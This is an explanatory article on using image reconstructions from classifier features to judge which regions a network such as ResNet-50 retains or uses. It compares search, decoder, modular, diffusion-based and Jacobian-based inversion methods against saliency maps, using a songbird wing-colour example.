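# Using image reconstructions to find which regions a classifier attends to

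## What a reconstruction from a classifier's features shows

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "indigo bunting" or "school bus". To get from picture to label, it computes a series of large arrays of numbers, called features or the classifier's internal representation of the picture. Feature inversion is any procedure that produces a picture, called a reconstruction, from features. Comparing the reconstruction with the original photograph gives an indication of what the features still contain, but it may not show which parts of the photograph the classifier relies on.

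*On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* (Furutanpey and Bunte, 2026) gives an example with two similar blue songbirds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. A chestnut patch on the wing helps to tell them apart. Furutanpey and Bunte passed a photograph of each species through ResNet-50, a widely used classifier made up mainly of 16 successive blocks of computation, and reconstructed both photographs from the features at late blocks. The chestnut patch is fainter in reconstructions from later blocks. An observer would probably conclude that the classifier has discarded the wing colour by the late blocks, and that its features can no longer separate the two birds.

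The second conclusion is wrong. Furutanpey and Bunte trained new classifiers to name bird species from the features at block 16, and others to name them from the reconstructed pictures. On 60 test photographs, 30 of each species, the classifiers using features were right 93.3% of the time and those using reconstructions 82.5%. The gap is six or seven photographs, so its exact size means little. The test also doesn't show what happened to the chestnut patch, since the new classifiers may have relied on the beak or the body shape. But the features clearly held more information about the species than someone looking at the faded wing would have guessed.

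### Layers, encoders and decoders

ResNet-50 is a neural network, a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and then applies a simple rule, such as setting negative values to zero. The input is a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The features at block 13 form a 14 × 14 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position, and from block 14 onwards they form a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The grid roughly preserves the layout of the picture, so one can speak of the features of a region, although each position also depends on a wide area around it. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities.

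The classifier's weights come from supervised training on labelled photographs, usually from ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes. Developers adjust the weights step by step to make the correct label more probable. The error they reduce measures only how well the network predicts the label, not how much of the picture its features preserve.

One way to invert the features at some layer is to treat the network up to that layer as an encoder with fixed weights and train a second network, the decoder, to produce an image from the features. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) trains the decoder R on many photographs i to minimize the squared difference ‖i − R(E(i))‖², where E is the encoder. The paper uses the quality of the reconstructions as a measure of how much information the features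 preserve. Other methods search for a suitable image directly, without training a decoder.

### Three meanings of "attends to"

Saying that a classifier attends to a region of a picture is ambiguous. It may mean that the region is retained (a decoder can recover its content from the features) or that it is used (altering its content changes the prediction). In a transformer, a type of network that divides the picture into patches, it may also mean that the region receives high attention weights. These weights are the proportions in which a transformer layer mixes information from all the patches to compute new features for each patch.

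A reconstruction directly shows only what information about the image the classifier's features retain. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) accordingly puts reconstruction in a different class from methods that modify the input. Those methods test what information the network uses, for instance by covering part of the picture with a grey square and recording how the network's output changes.

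A region that the classifier uses always leaves some trace in the features, because altering the region can't change the logits without also changing the features in between. The features can also retain a region that the classifier doesn't use, either because later layers give those features no weight or because they affect only the scores of classes that have no chance of winning.

Attention weights are a weaker guide to both retention and use. A high weight indicates that one layer drew heavily on one patch, but not what information it drew or whether the label depended on it. The weights can also be erratic. Allakhverdov and colleagues cite work in which attention maps outline objects neatly, even though the models were not trained on object outlines. They also cite work on "pathological attention patterns" in large vision transformers. Other researchers removed these patterns by changing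 the architecture. ResNet-50 has no attention weights, so only retention and use apply to the two birds.

### Why information can only fall with depth

The case for inverting features rests on a theorem. Let X be the picture and Z the features at some layer. The mutual information between them is

I(X; Z) = Σ p(x, z) log₂ [ p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of pictures and feature values. It measures, in bits, how much knowledge of the features reduces uncertainty about the picture, and it is zero when the two are independent. Suppose now that a network computes the features Z₂ from Z₁ alone, with no other access to the picture. The data processing inequality then states that

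I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁).

The data processing inequality implies that information about the picture can stay constant or fall from layer to layer, but never rise. *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (2018) shows that it stays constant only if the later layer still contains everything the earlier one contained about the picture. According to the paper, each layer should lose some information, because most layers are probably not invertible. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) adds that one can cut a simple layered network at any layer and treat the part before the cut as an encoder and the part after it as a decoder.

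The reconstruction is one more step in the chain, because the decoder receives information about the photograph only through the features. If the wing in the reconstruction reliably changes colour when the wing in the photograph does, the features must carry the wing colour. If the reconstructed wing does not change, the features may still carry the colour, because the decoder can lose information that is present in them, as the two birds illustrate. A single reconstruction calls for some care even where it looks right, since a decoder trained on many photographs can add a plausible detail that does not come from the features. This contribution of the decoder is called the decoder prior.

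Skip connections complicate the theorem. A skip connection carries an early layer's output past the layers that follow and feeds it into a later one, which may then contain more information about the picture than the layer immediately before it. Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, observed such increases early in training in a U-Net, a network that marks out objects in medical images. ResNet-50 also has skip connections, but each runs from the start of a block to its end. Everything after a block depends only on that block's output, so the inequality holds from one block to the next. It need not hold for a layer inside a block, because the skip connection bypasses that layer.

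The theorem is also difficult to apply because a network without randomness often gives any two pictures at least slightly different features. The features then determine the picture completely, and the mutual information reveals nothing about the network. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) raises this problem and instead measures how much of each layer's own input a specified decoder can recover. In seven of nine ImageNet classifiers, a linear decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last, counting only layers whose filters span more than one position. In an eighth, EfficientNet-B0, the share rose from 49% to 79% at the final such layer. This rise does not contradict the theorem, because the score measures recovery of each layer's own input, not of the original photograph.

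### Why a classifier may keep what it does not need

The theorem puts an upper limit on the information the features contain, but it does not imply that a layer discards all information that is useless for predicting the label. A reconstruction would be a good guide to the regions the classifier uses only if the layer did discard all of it.

*i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) presents a classifier that discards nothing until its final averaging and projection onto the classes. Each block splits the features into two halves. It rearranges the numbers in one half and adds to the other half a quantity computed from the first. Subtracting the same quantity undoes the step. To shrink the grid, i-RevNet moves values into additional numbers per position instead of discarding them as an ordinary network does. One can therefore recover the photograph from the features at any depth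 before the final averaging.

This network had an error of 24.7% on ImageNet, the same as a 50-layer ResNet, but it had 181 million weights and the ResNet had 26 million. A second version with 29 million weights had an error of 26.7%, so the constraint reduced accuracy somewhat at a similar size. Still, a reconstruction from the last block of i-RevNet would show every leaf and pebble in the background, but not which of them affected the label.

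i-RevNet preserves the picture because its designers forced it to, but an ordinary classifier is under no such constraint. According to one influential theory, the information bottleneck, supervised training leads a network to compress away whatever the label does not require. The evidence for this is mixed. Spiridonov and colleagues report in their review that early experiments on small networks found a compression phase during training, that later ones with a different activation function did not, and that the results depend heavily on how one estimates mutual information. Furutanpey and Bunte argue on theoretical grounds that the training objective does not by itself determine what an encoder retains, since two encoders can achieve the same training error while only one of them preserves distinctions between pictures that the task treats as identical. Researchers therefore need to measure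 how much each classifier retains.

### The first inversions of deep classifiers

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, were the first to systematically invert the deep classifiers of that period. They asked what information an output preserves, whereas earlier visualisation methods had addressed how the output comes about. Their procedure starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the features match those of a given photograph, while penalising unnatural-looking pictures. They applied it to AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Only the convolutional layers' features form a grid.

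Reconstructions from the convolutional layers resembled the photograph but grew fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers were made up of similar parts, and a flamingo came back as several flamingos at different positions and scales. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the deepest layers hold "just a sketch" of the objects, which is enough for the network to classify them. Their longer study, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016), treated the differences among such reconstructions as the actual finding, because they reveal which changes to a picture leave its features the same.

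Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder instead. A decoder that minimises squared error converges on the average of the natural pictures that could have produced the features, so uncertain details come out blurred and well-determined ones sharp. Their decoder, applied to nearly the same network, recovered colours and the approximate positions of objects even from the final class probabilities, whereas the earlier method had lost both in the upper layers. The "sketch" was therefore partly a product of the earlier inversion method.

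Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple, made green and blue versions of it, and reconstructed all three from the 1,000 scores of the last layer. The reconstructions reproduced the colours accurately. The researchers then repeated the process with only the five largest scores, and again with only the others. Quality depended mostly on the many small scores of classes that the network had not predicted, and little on the top five. Colour also affected how the network classified the apple, so here the network both retained and used it. But the predicted label depends on which score is largest, while most of the recoverable picture comes from the others, so even a reconstruction from the last layer mostly shows content that did not decide the label.

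### What a saliency map adds

Saliency maps are a more common way to study what a classifier attends to. They are heat maps that score each part of a picture by its estimated influence on a prediction. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a well-known version. The method starts from the logit of one class, say "tiger cat", and computes how strongly that logit would respond to a small change in each feature at each position in the last convolutional layer. It averages these responses over all positions to get one weight per feature. It then multiplies each feature map (the values of one feature across the grid) by its weight, adds up the results, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the photograph.

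A Grad-CAM map is specific to a class. For a photograph with a cat and a boxer dog, it highlights the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". A reconstruction is the same picture for every class, so it cannot show this difference. Grad-CAM also indicates which regions the classifier uses, but this is only an estimate, because its weights describe the effect of very small changes to the features, and removing a whole region is a large change.

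The map does not show what in the region the classifier responded to. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the heat map easily locates the cat but leaves unclear why the network predicts "tiger cat" in particular. To show the stripes, they had to combine it with a second, finer visualisation. The grid is also coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for VGG-16, one of the classifiers they tested. At block 16 of ResNet-50 it would have 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, and the wing region that Furutanpey and Bunte enlarged would have the area of four and a half cells. A warm spot there would suggest that something about the wing raised the score, but it would not show whether that was the chestnut patch, the blue around it or the outline of the feathers.

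## Choosing a layer and an inversion method

Finding out what information ResNet-50 retains about a grosbeak's wing requires choosing which layer's features to invert and which inversion method to use. The layer limits how precisely a reconstruction can locate what the features contain. The method fills in details that the features don't determine, so it affects how much of the reconstruction is evidence about the classifier.

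### Which layer to invert

The outputs of ResNet-50 range from several times the photograph's 150,528 numbers down to 1,000.

| Output | Shape | Numbers | What a reconstruction can show about regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 | Very little, since almost every region comes back |
| Block 7 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | Early loss of detail, in cells of 8 × 8 pixels |
| Block 13 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 | Loss of detail, in cells of 16 × 16 pixels |
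| Block 16 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 | What remains before pooling, in cells of 32 × 32 pixels |
| Pooled features | 2,048 | 2,048 | Content of the picture as a whole, with location only implicit |
| Logits | 1,000 | 1,000 | The same, from class scores alone |

Nearly the whole picture can be reconstructed from a classifier's early layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the first few layers of AlexNet and two similar networks were almost exactly invertible. In *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) searched directly for pixels that would reproduce ResNet-50's features for 100 photographs. The reconstructions had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy, where higher is better) of 28.9 decibels at layer 12 and 8.0 at layer 36. A good reconstruction from an early layer confirms that the inversion method works, but it reveals little about attention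 because the classifier has discarded hardly any information about the image by that point.

The usual choice for studying regions is the last layer with a spatial grid, which in ResNet-50 is the output of block 16. Anything missing from these features can no longer affect the label, and each grid cell's 2,048 numbers still correspond to a part of the photograph. But each cell also draws on a wide area around that part, called the receptive field. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, it is 196 pixels wide in a 224-pixel photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted only a central 5 × 5 window of features in a network much like AlexNet, and in some layers the reconstructed area was clearly smaller than the receptive field. A cell's features seem to describe mainly the area near it, but some of their content may come from further away.

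After block 16, ResNet-50 averages each of the 2,048 features over the 49 positions and computes the logits from the averages, so shuffling the 49 cells would leave every logit unchanged. A reconstruction from block 16 may correctly place the bird in the upper left, but that position has no further effect on the label.

Averaging removes explicit location. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, trained one decoder on the full grid and another of the same kind on the averages, then reconstructed 10,000 photographs with each. ResNet-50 gave the reconstruction the same top label as the original in 63% of cases with the grid and 22% with the averages. ResNet-50 computes its own label from the averages, so they contain the class information, but the decoder usually failed to turn it into a picture that ResNet-50 would classify the same way.

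Some location information survives pooling. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that networks encode absolute position in their channels, the separate features that pooling averages. For example, a channel that responds only to objects on the left would still have a high average when an object is there. Recovering position depended on the order of the channels, while object recognition hardly did. A decoder may therefore put the bird in roughly the right place from pooled features, but that reconstruction does not justify claiming that the classifier kept the wing and dropped the branch beside it. Fully connected layers have the same problem. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that reconstruction error roughly doubled between AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which outputs a 6 × 6 × 256 grid of features, and the first fully connected layer, which outputs 4,096 numbers with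 no grid.

Transformers complicate the choice because their last grid may be useless for this purpose. A Vision Transformer (ViT) computes a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the photograph. ViT-B/32 has 49 patch tokens of 768 numbers each and a class token, and it computes the label from the class token alone. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, set individual patch tokens to zero while the network processed 128 photographs, and found that doing this at the last layer had no effect on the prediction. Even an excellent reconstruction from the final patch tokens could therefore show only content that can no longer affect the label, so an earlier layer is a better choice.

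### Searching for a matching image

The first method, the search that Mahendran and Vedaldi used, needs no training. Let Φ be the classifier up to the chosen layer and x₀ the photograph. The search looks for the image x that minimises

C · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + R(x),

where R is a regulariser that penalises unnatural images and C sets how much the match counts against it. At each step, the search works backwards through the network to find how each pixel should change, and changes the pixels slightly. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 300 such steps, starting from random noise. Their regulariser penalised extreme pixel values and large differences between neighbouring pixels, and they lowered C from 300 in early layers to 1 in the deepest.

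In deep layers, many images match the features about equally well. Shu ran a search of this kind on 16 photographs with ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. The features of the resulting images had a cosine similarity of 0.958 with the target features, where 1 is a perfect match. Pixel for pixel, the images had a similarity of only 0.035 with the original photographs, and 0.101 with one another when the search started from different noise. The starting noise and the regulariser determined which matching images the search found.

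Repeating the search makes this ambiguity useful. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a piece of abstract art four times from a late convolutional layer of VGG-16. The texture was similar each time, but the corners, edges and colours were in different places. Features that stay the same between runs are harder to interpret than those that vary, since the regulariser may have imposed the constant features on every run.

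Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, used search to ask the converse question, namely how many different sets of features lead back to the same image. They define what features represent by what a specified procedure π recovers from them, whatever image originally produced them. The readout representation of an image s is then the set of all features from which π recovers it:

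H(s) = { h : π(h) = s }.

To estimate how large this set is, they added noise to the features of 64 ImageNet photographs and ran the search on the noisy features. In the early layers of VGG19, the search returned images that correlated above 0.9 with the originals, even when the noisy features correlated only 0.3 with the true ones. Middle layers also tolerated a great deal of noise. Most of these runs used a regulariser called the Deep Image Prior, in which an untrained network produces the image and the search adjusts that network's weights instead of the pixels. Onoo and colleagues obtained similar results without it.

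Early and middle layers evidently store the image redundantly. Inversion can recover a region intact even when noise has swamped much of the feature array, so a good reconstruction does not show that the classifier computed every feature accurately. The definition also states that recovery depends on the inversion procedure.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search requires access to the network's weights. On an ordinary processor, it takes from a few seconds for early layers to a few minutes for deep ones, and a graphics processor (GPU) makes it at least ten times faster. Search suits a small number of photographs, especially for finding changes to a picture that leave its features the same.

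### Training a decoder, and why it blurs

A decoder takes longer to set up but then reconstructs each photograph quickly. Training it requires only photographs paired with their features, not the classifier's weights. The standard objective is the squared error E‖x − f(φ)‖², where x is a photograph, φ its features and f the decoder.

A short derivation shows why such a decoder converges on an average. Consider all natural photographs that share the same features φ. Let m be their average, weighted by how common each one is, and let c be the single picture that the decoder outputs for φ. The expected error splits into two parts:

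E[‖x − c‖² | φ] = E[‖x − m‖² | φ] + ‖m − c‖².

The decoder can't influence the first part, which measures how much the compatible photographs differ from one another. The second part is zero only when c equals m, so the best possible decoder outputs the average.

Suppose that, given the features, a pixel on the wing is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A decoder that always outputs black is off by 1 half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A decoder that always outputs grey (0.5) has an average squared error of only 0.25, so training favours grey. Similarly, if the features show that the wing has an edge but not exactly where, the average over all its possible positions is a gradual transition. A decoder that is too small or hasn't trained for long enough adds more blur.

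The average is usually not a natural photograph, and its features generally differ from φ because the classifier is not linear. The classifier may therefore misclassify the reconstruction with the lowest squared error, even if it classified the original picture correctly.

The average also depends on the training photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on older, hand-designed features computed from greyscale pictures. Although the features contained no colour, the decoders produced green grass and blue sky, and occasionally coloured an object wrongly. A decoder may likewise add typical colours learned from its training photographs when it reconstructs an image from a classifier's features.

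For AlexNet, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained each decoder for 15 to 60 passes through ImageNet. A trained decoder then produced one reconstruction in about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for a search. It always produces the same picture from the same features, so it is the natural choice for comparing regions across many photographs.

### Inverting a transformer one module at a time

A researcher who wants to follow a picture through a large network needs a decoder for every stage, and the deeper the stage, the larger the decoder. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, instead divide the network into successive modules. For each module j they train an inverse module gⱼ to predict the module's input from its output, by minimising

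E‖xⱼ₋₁ − gⱼ(xⱼ)‖²,

where x₀ is the photograph and xⱼ the output of module j. To reconstruct a picture from the third module, one applies g₃, then g₂, then g₁.

If a network has p weights in n equal modules, and each decoder is as large as the part of the network it inverts, separate decoders need p(n + 1)/2 weights in total, while inverse modules need only p. For DETR, a network that finds and labels objects, Rathjens and colleagues needed 96 million weights with inverse modules instead of 358 million with separate decoders, and 51 minutes per training pass instead of 114. Most modules trained for about 100 passes. For ViT, which they divided into only two modules, the two methods needed nearly the same number of weights.

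Errors accumulate along the chain of inverse modules, so modular reconstructions are less accurate pixel by pixel, but they can be easier to recognise. At the last stage of Swin, a transformer that merges patches as it goes deeper, a conventional decoder had the lower squared error (0.018 against 0.029), but Swin correctly classified 46% of the modular reconstructions and 17% of the conventional ones. For ViT, the two methods tied at 60%. Where information is missing, a conventional decoder produces a grey average of photographs. An inverse module averages over features instead, and the next inverse module may turn that average into a plausible object that did not necessarily come from the photograph.

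The main finding is a contrast between DETR and ViT. DETR passes the output of a ResNet-50 through two transformer stages, while ViT applies a transformer almost directly to the image patches. Rathjens and colleagues recoloured objects and reconstructed the pictures from successive stages of each model. Reconstructions from DETR's ResNet-50 showed the new colours. The colours faded after the first transformer stage, and after the second, a stop sign recoloured green was red again and a giraffe recoloured grey was yellow. Shapes also became more typical, with a horse turned to face the other way, and objects that DETR had not detected disappeared. In ViT, colours and shapes were preserved at every stage.

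The typical colours could have come from the inverse modules, which learned what stop signs usually look like. Rathjens and colleagues therefore tested the original networks on recoloured photographs, without any reconstruction. ViT's accuracy fell, while DETR performed as well as before. DETR's result fits the reconstructions well, but it shows only that DETR does not need the colour, and its features may still contain it.

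In a further experiment, Rathjens and colleagues replaced 20% of the tokens with noise. In ViT's reconstructions, the noise stayed in the corresponding patches. In DETR's, the usual inverse modules filled the gaps so smoothly that the damaged positions were no longer visible. Even when they restricted the last inverse module to one token per patch, tokens damaged before the first transformer stage blended in after that stage. DETR's features at one position therefore contain information about other positions, so one can't read its reconstructions region by region as one can with ViT's.

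The contrast seems to come from the architecture more than from the task. Reconstructions from DETR showed the same typical colours and shapes after Rathjens and colleagues retrained it to classify ImageNet photographs. The effect weakened as they removed the later parts of its ResNet-50. They conclude that the ResNet-50 is a major cause, though they did not show that it is the only one. Modular inversion is worth the effort for comparisons like this across several stages of a large network, but it has little advantage over an ordinary decoder for a single layer.

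### Generative decoders

A generative decoder outputs one plausible picture instead of an average. One type, the generative adversarial network (GAN), trains the decoder against a second network that learns to distinguish the decoder's pictures from photographs, which penalises blur. Researchers have even used GANs to reconstruct images from logits. More recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture remains.

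Neukirch and colleagues kept the weights of a pretrained diffusion model fixed and added a trainable branch that receives the 7 × 7 × 2,048 features φ. An earlier method, representation-conditioned diffusion, used only pooled features. Training minimises E‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, φ)‖², where zₜ is a compressed version of the photograph mixed with random noise ε, t indicates how much noise there is, and ε̂ is the network's prediction of that noise. This is again a squared error, but the network now averages over possible noise at a single step. Each step settles some of the undetermined details, and later steps build on them, so the result is one sharp picture.

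The sharpness of a reconstruction doesn't show what the features contain. Reconstructions from ResNet-50 had the right composition but often the wrong colours and textures. Those from two newer classifiers, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, were much closer to the originals, which suggests that their features hold more detail. The output also depends on the random noise, the millions of pictures used to train the diffusion model, and a text prompt requesting a "high-quality, detailed, and professional image". Generating several pictures from the same features is a simple precaution. If the wing patch is chestnut in one and grey in another, the features probably don't determine its colour. Even if it is chestnut in all of them, the colour may come from the diffusion model, which may have learned that such birds have chestnut patches.

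Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, estimate this uncertainty directly. Their first network predicts from the features both the average μ of the compatible images, in compressed form, and how they vary around it. It thus provides the starting point

z₀ = μ(φ) + A(φ)ε,

where ε is random noise and the matrix A scales it according to the predicted variation, including correlations between neighbouring positions. A second network, which also receives the features, gradually moves z₀ to a realistic image. On five networks, including ConvNeXt and the self-supervised DINOv3, the results resembled the originals more closely on perceptual measures than those of all the competing methods. For questions about regions, the intermediate result is at least as useful. The predicted spread forms a map of where the features leave the picture open, which a sharp reconstruction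 conceals. The map somewhat overstates this uncertainty, since errors in the predicted average add to it.

Another method combines a diffusion model with a search. Zhang and colleagues look for an input v to the diffusion model D whose output picture D(v) reproduces the target features, minimising ‖Φ(D(v)) − Φ(x₀)‖² plus a smoothness penalty. At layer 36 of ResNet-50, this gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.9 decibels, compared with 8.0 for the plain pixel search. At layer 48, near the end of the network, the ratio fell to 5.2 decibels and the pictures were no longer meaningful.

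A short text description then raised it to 14.9. But the test photographs had simple backgrounds, and the descriptions were "blue sky", "a piece of grassland" and "snow", so much of the improvement may have come from the words rather than the features. In another case, describing a yellow pickup truck by a road did not improve the result, apparently because the truck the model generated differed from the one in the photograph. Leaving out any description of the picture is safer when studying a classifier.

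Neukirch and colleagues trained each decoder for 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs, and each picture then took about 4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues' method needs no training, but it takes 1,500 search steps per photograph, each of which runs the diffusion model for 20 steps, for a total of 30,000 diffusion steps. Generative decoders are most useful for showing what a blurred region might look like in detail, if one looks at several samples.

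### Going back through the network's own derivatives

The last method uses no image generator and no search. It relies on the derivatives that also underlie training and Grad-CAM. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives ∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ, which describe how strongly each feature hᵢ responds to a small change in each pixel value xⱼ. For block 16 of ResNet-50 it would have about 15 billion entries. Fortunately, one rarely needs the matrix itself. Given a weight qᵢ for each feature, backpropagation computes the vector-Jacobian product

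Jᵀq, whose entry for pixel value j is Σᵢ qᵢ ∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ,

in a single backward pass. With q set to the features themselves, the result has the shape of a picture, and one might take it for a reconstruction.

The vector-Jacobian product exaggerates whatever the network is sensitive to instead of undoing the network's computation. Suppose a network takes two pixels and computes the features h₁ = 10x₁ and h₂ = 0.1x₂, so the picture (1, 1) has the features (10, 0.1). An inverse would divide by 10 and 0.1 to return (1, 1), but the vector-Jacobian product multiplies by them again and returns (100, 0.01). For ResNet-18, Shu measured a cosine similarity of 0.0002 between the raw product and the photograph.

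Shu's source-grounded inversion corrects the signal in stages:

1. Run the photograph through the network and store all intermediate features, which fix the derivatives.
2. Divide the network into sections. At each boundary, use 4,096 other photographs to fit a matrix G that predicts the true features from the vector-Jacobian product. The fit is a form of linear regression with a direct solution, G = S_HR (S_RR + λI)⁻¹. S_HR averages the products of true features and signals, S_RR those of the signals with themselves, and the small constant λ stabilises the result.
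3. Use the derivatives in the forward direction to check how well the estimate explains the features at the next boundary, and correct it with a second fitted matrix.
4. Start from the features of interest and repeat the correction at each boundary until the pixels.

On ResNet-18, the first correction raised the similarity to the photograph to 0.901 and the second to 0.938. On ViT-B/32 the figures were 0.312 and 0.702. One inversion took 0.14 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for a search of 2,000 steps.

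The high similarities do not show that the features retained the photograph, because the derivatives can supply most of the picture. When Shu combined the features of photograph A with the derivatives from photograph B's forward pass, the result for ResNet-18 had a similarity of 0.939 with B and 0.034 with A. The derivatives probably supply so much because they depend on which features are zero, and this on-off pattern contains a great deal of information. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the pattern alone was enough for an almost unchanged reconstruction. Here the patterns of all the earlier layers contribute as well. The data processing inequality does not limit such a picture to the information in the features, because the derivatives also carry information about the photograph.

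Shu intends the method to show what a chosen feature responds to in a known photograph, not to recover the photograph, and treats similarity to it only as a description of the output. Different channels give different pictures, and features set to zero give an empty one, so the output does depend on the choice of feature. Shu also used the method to trace single patch tokens in ViT-B/32. The token's own patch held 42% of the output's magnitude at layer 2, 14% at layer 8 and 6.5% at layer 14, whereas an even spread over 49 patches would give 2%. The method suits such questions, especially when there are many of them, but it is the wrong choice for measuring what the features retain.

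### Comparing the methods

A sensible first step for the two songbirds would be to train a squared-error decoder on the output of block 16, because its blur is easy to interpret. Several samples from a generative decoder could then show which wing colours are compatible with the features. The compute requirements below come from different networks and hardware, so they indicate only orders of magnitude.

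| Method | Requires | Reported cost | Output also depends on | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a matching image | Network weights | No training; 6 to 24 seconds per image | Starting noise and regulariser | A few photographs; finding changes that leave the features the same |
| Squared-error decoder | Pairs of images and features | 15 to 60 passes through ImageNet; then 5 milliseconds per image | Training photographs, through the average | Comparing regions across many photographs |
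| Modular inversion | Features at several stages | 51 minutes per training pass for DETR, 377 for ViT | What each inverse module has learned about typical features | Following a large network through its stages |
| Generative decoder | Pairs of images and features; often a pretrained image model | 45 to 60 hours of training; then 4 seconds per image | Random noise, the image model and any text prompt | Seeing detailed pictures compatible with the features |
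| Source-grounded inversion | Network weights and the original photograph | Calibration on 4,096 photographs; then 0.14 seconds per image | The photograph's own forward pass | Tracing chosen features in a known photograph |

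## Separating what the classifier lost from what the decoder could not draw

If a blue grosbeak's chestnut wing patch is grey in the reconstruction, either ResNet-50 discarded the colour or the decoder failed to recover it. If the patch is chestnut, the colour may come from the features or from the decoder's prior.

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes these errors for image reconstruction in general. Blur and missing texture make a reconstruction worse, but the paper uses "hallucination" only for content that looks meaningful, comes from the reconstruction procedure and has no support in the measurement. Some hallucinations look reasonable until compared with the original. Anyone studying a classifier has the original photograph and can make that comparison, but it exposes only the wrong guesses, because a decoder that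 correctly guesses a typical colour leaves no visible error.

### A reference autoencoder

Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, deal with weak decoders by training another network for comparison. Their method, ClaDec (short for classifier-decoder), has four steps:

1. Train the classifier as usual, then fix its weights.
2. Train a decoder to reproduce each picture from the classifier's features at the chosen layer.
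3. Build a reference autoencoder with the same encoder and decoder designs, and train both halves together only to reproduce pictures.
4. Compare the original with both reconstructions, and attribute a difference to the classifier only if it is absent from the reference reconstruction.

The ClaDec experiments used an 11-layer VGG and a 10-layer ResNet as classifiers. The pictures were about 32 × 32 pixels and came from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothing in 10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (colour pictures in 100 classes). Producing the explanations takes roughly as much computation as training the classifier.

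For example, neither last-layer reconstruction of Fashion-MNIST handbags reproduced fine texture, so the missing texture is not evidence about the classifier. The reference reproduced the grey tones, but the decoder working from the classifier's features did not. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier does not rely on grey tones. A safer conclusion is that this decoder could not recover them from the classifier's last layer.

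Dosovitskiy and Brox had earlier used a similar baseline, training AlexNet's own weights along with the decoder's. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed pictures almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer, much better than a decoder for the original AlexNet did. They took the gap as an estimate of how much information AlexNet loses because of its training objective.

Comparing with the reference can't reveal losses caused by the network's design, because the reference shares that design. The first layer of AlexNet moves its filters four pixels at a time and then keeps only local maxima, and even the autoencoder reconstructed pictures rather poorly from it. The error was much lower without the four-pixel steps. AlexNet loses this detail, but ClaDec's rule would not attribute the loss to the classifier, because the reference loses the same detail.

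The rule can also lead us to conclude wrongly that the classifier lost a detail. The reference encoder learns to produce features that its decoder can use, but the classifier does not. A detail missing only from the classifier's reconstruction may therefore still be in its features, in a form that is hard to decode. The reference shows that this decoder design can draw the detail from some set of features, but not that it would have found the detail in the classifier's features.

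The reference does not control for invented content either. Dosovitskiy and Brox gave their decoders random values for AlexNet's features, drawing each value separately from that feature's usual range. Decoders trained on the fully connected layers of the original AlexNet produced fairly realistic pictures, while the autoencoders' decoders produced much less natural ones. A decoder that receives less information apparently relies more on what pictures usually look like. The reference decoder therefore has a weaker prior, so the classifier's decoder may add typical content that the reference reconstruction lacks.

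In one CIFAR-100 picture, a palm tree stands on a white beach, but in the reconstruction from ResNet's last layer, the ground is green. This suggests that the last layer did not determine the ground, and the green may be the average ground in the decoder's training pictures. Schneider and Vlachos also found that the ground differed strongly between the VGG and ResNet reconstructions, while the two reference reconstructions looked alike. So the difference probably comes from the classifiers, but it is hard to tell which part of it they determined.

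### Testing whether the reconstructions help with the task

Schneider and Vlachos also test what they call fidelity, the degree to which an explanation captures the classifier's behaviour. They train a new classifier on the reconstructions from the original classifier's features, and another of the same design on the reference reconstructions. The measure is the difference in accuracy,

ΔAcc = Acc(classifier's features) − Acc(reference),

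which should be positive. They reason that explanations of a good classifier should help with the task that the classifier performs, even if they resemble the original pictures less closely.

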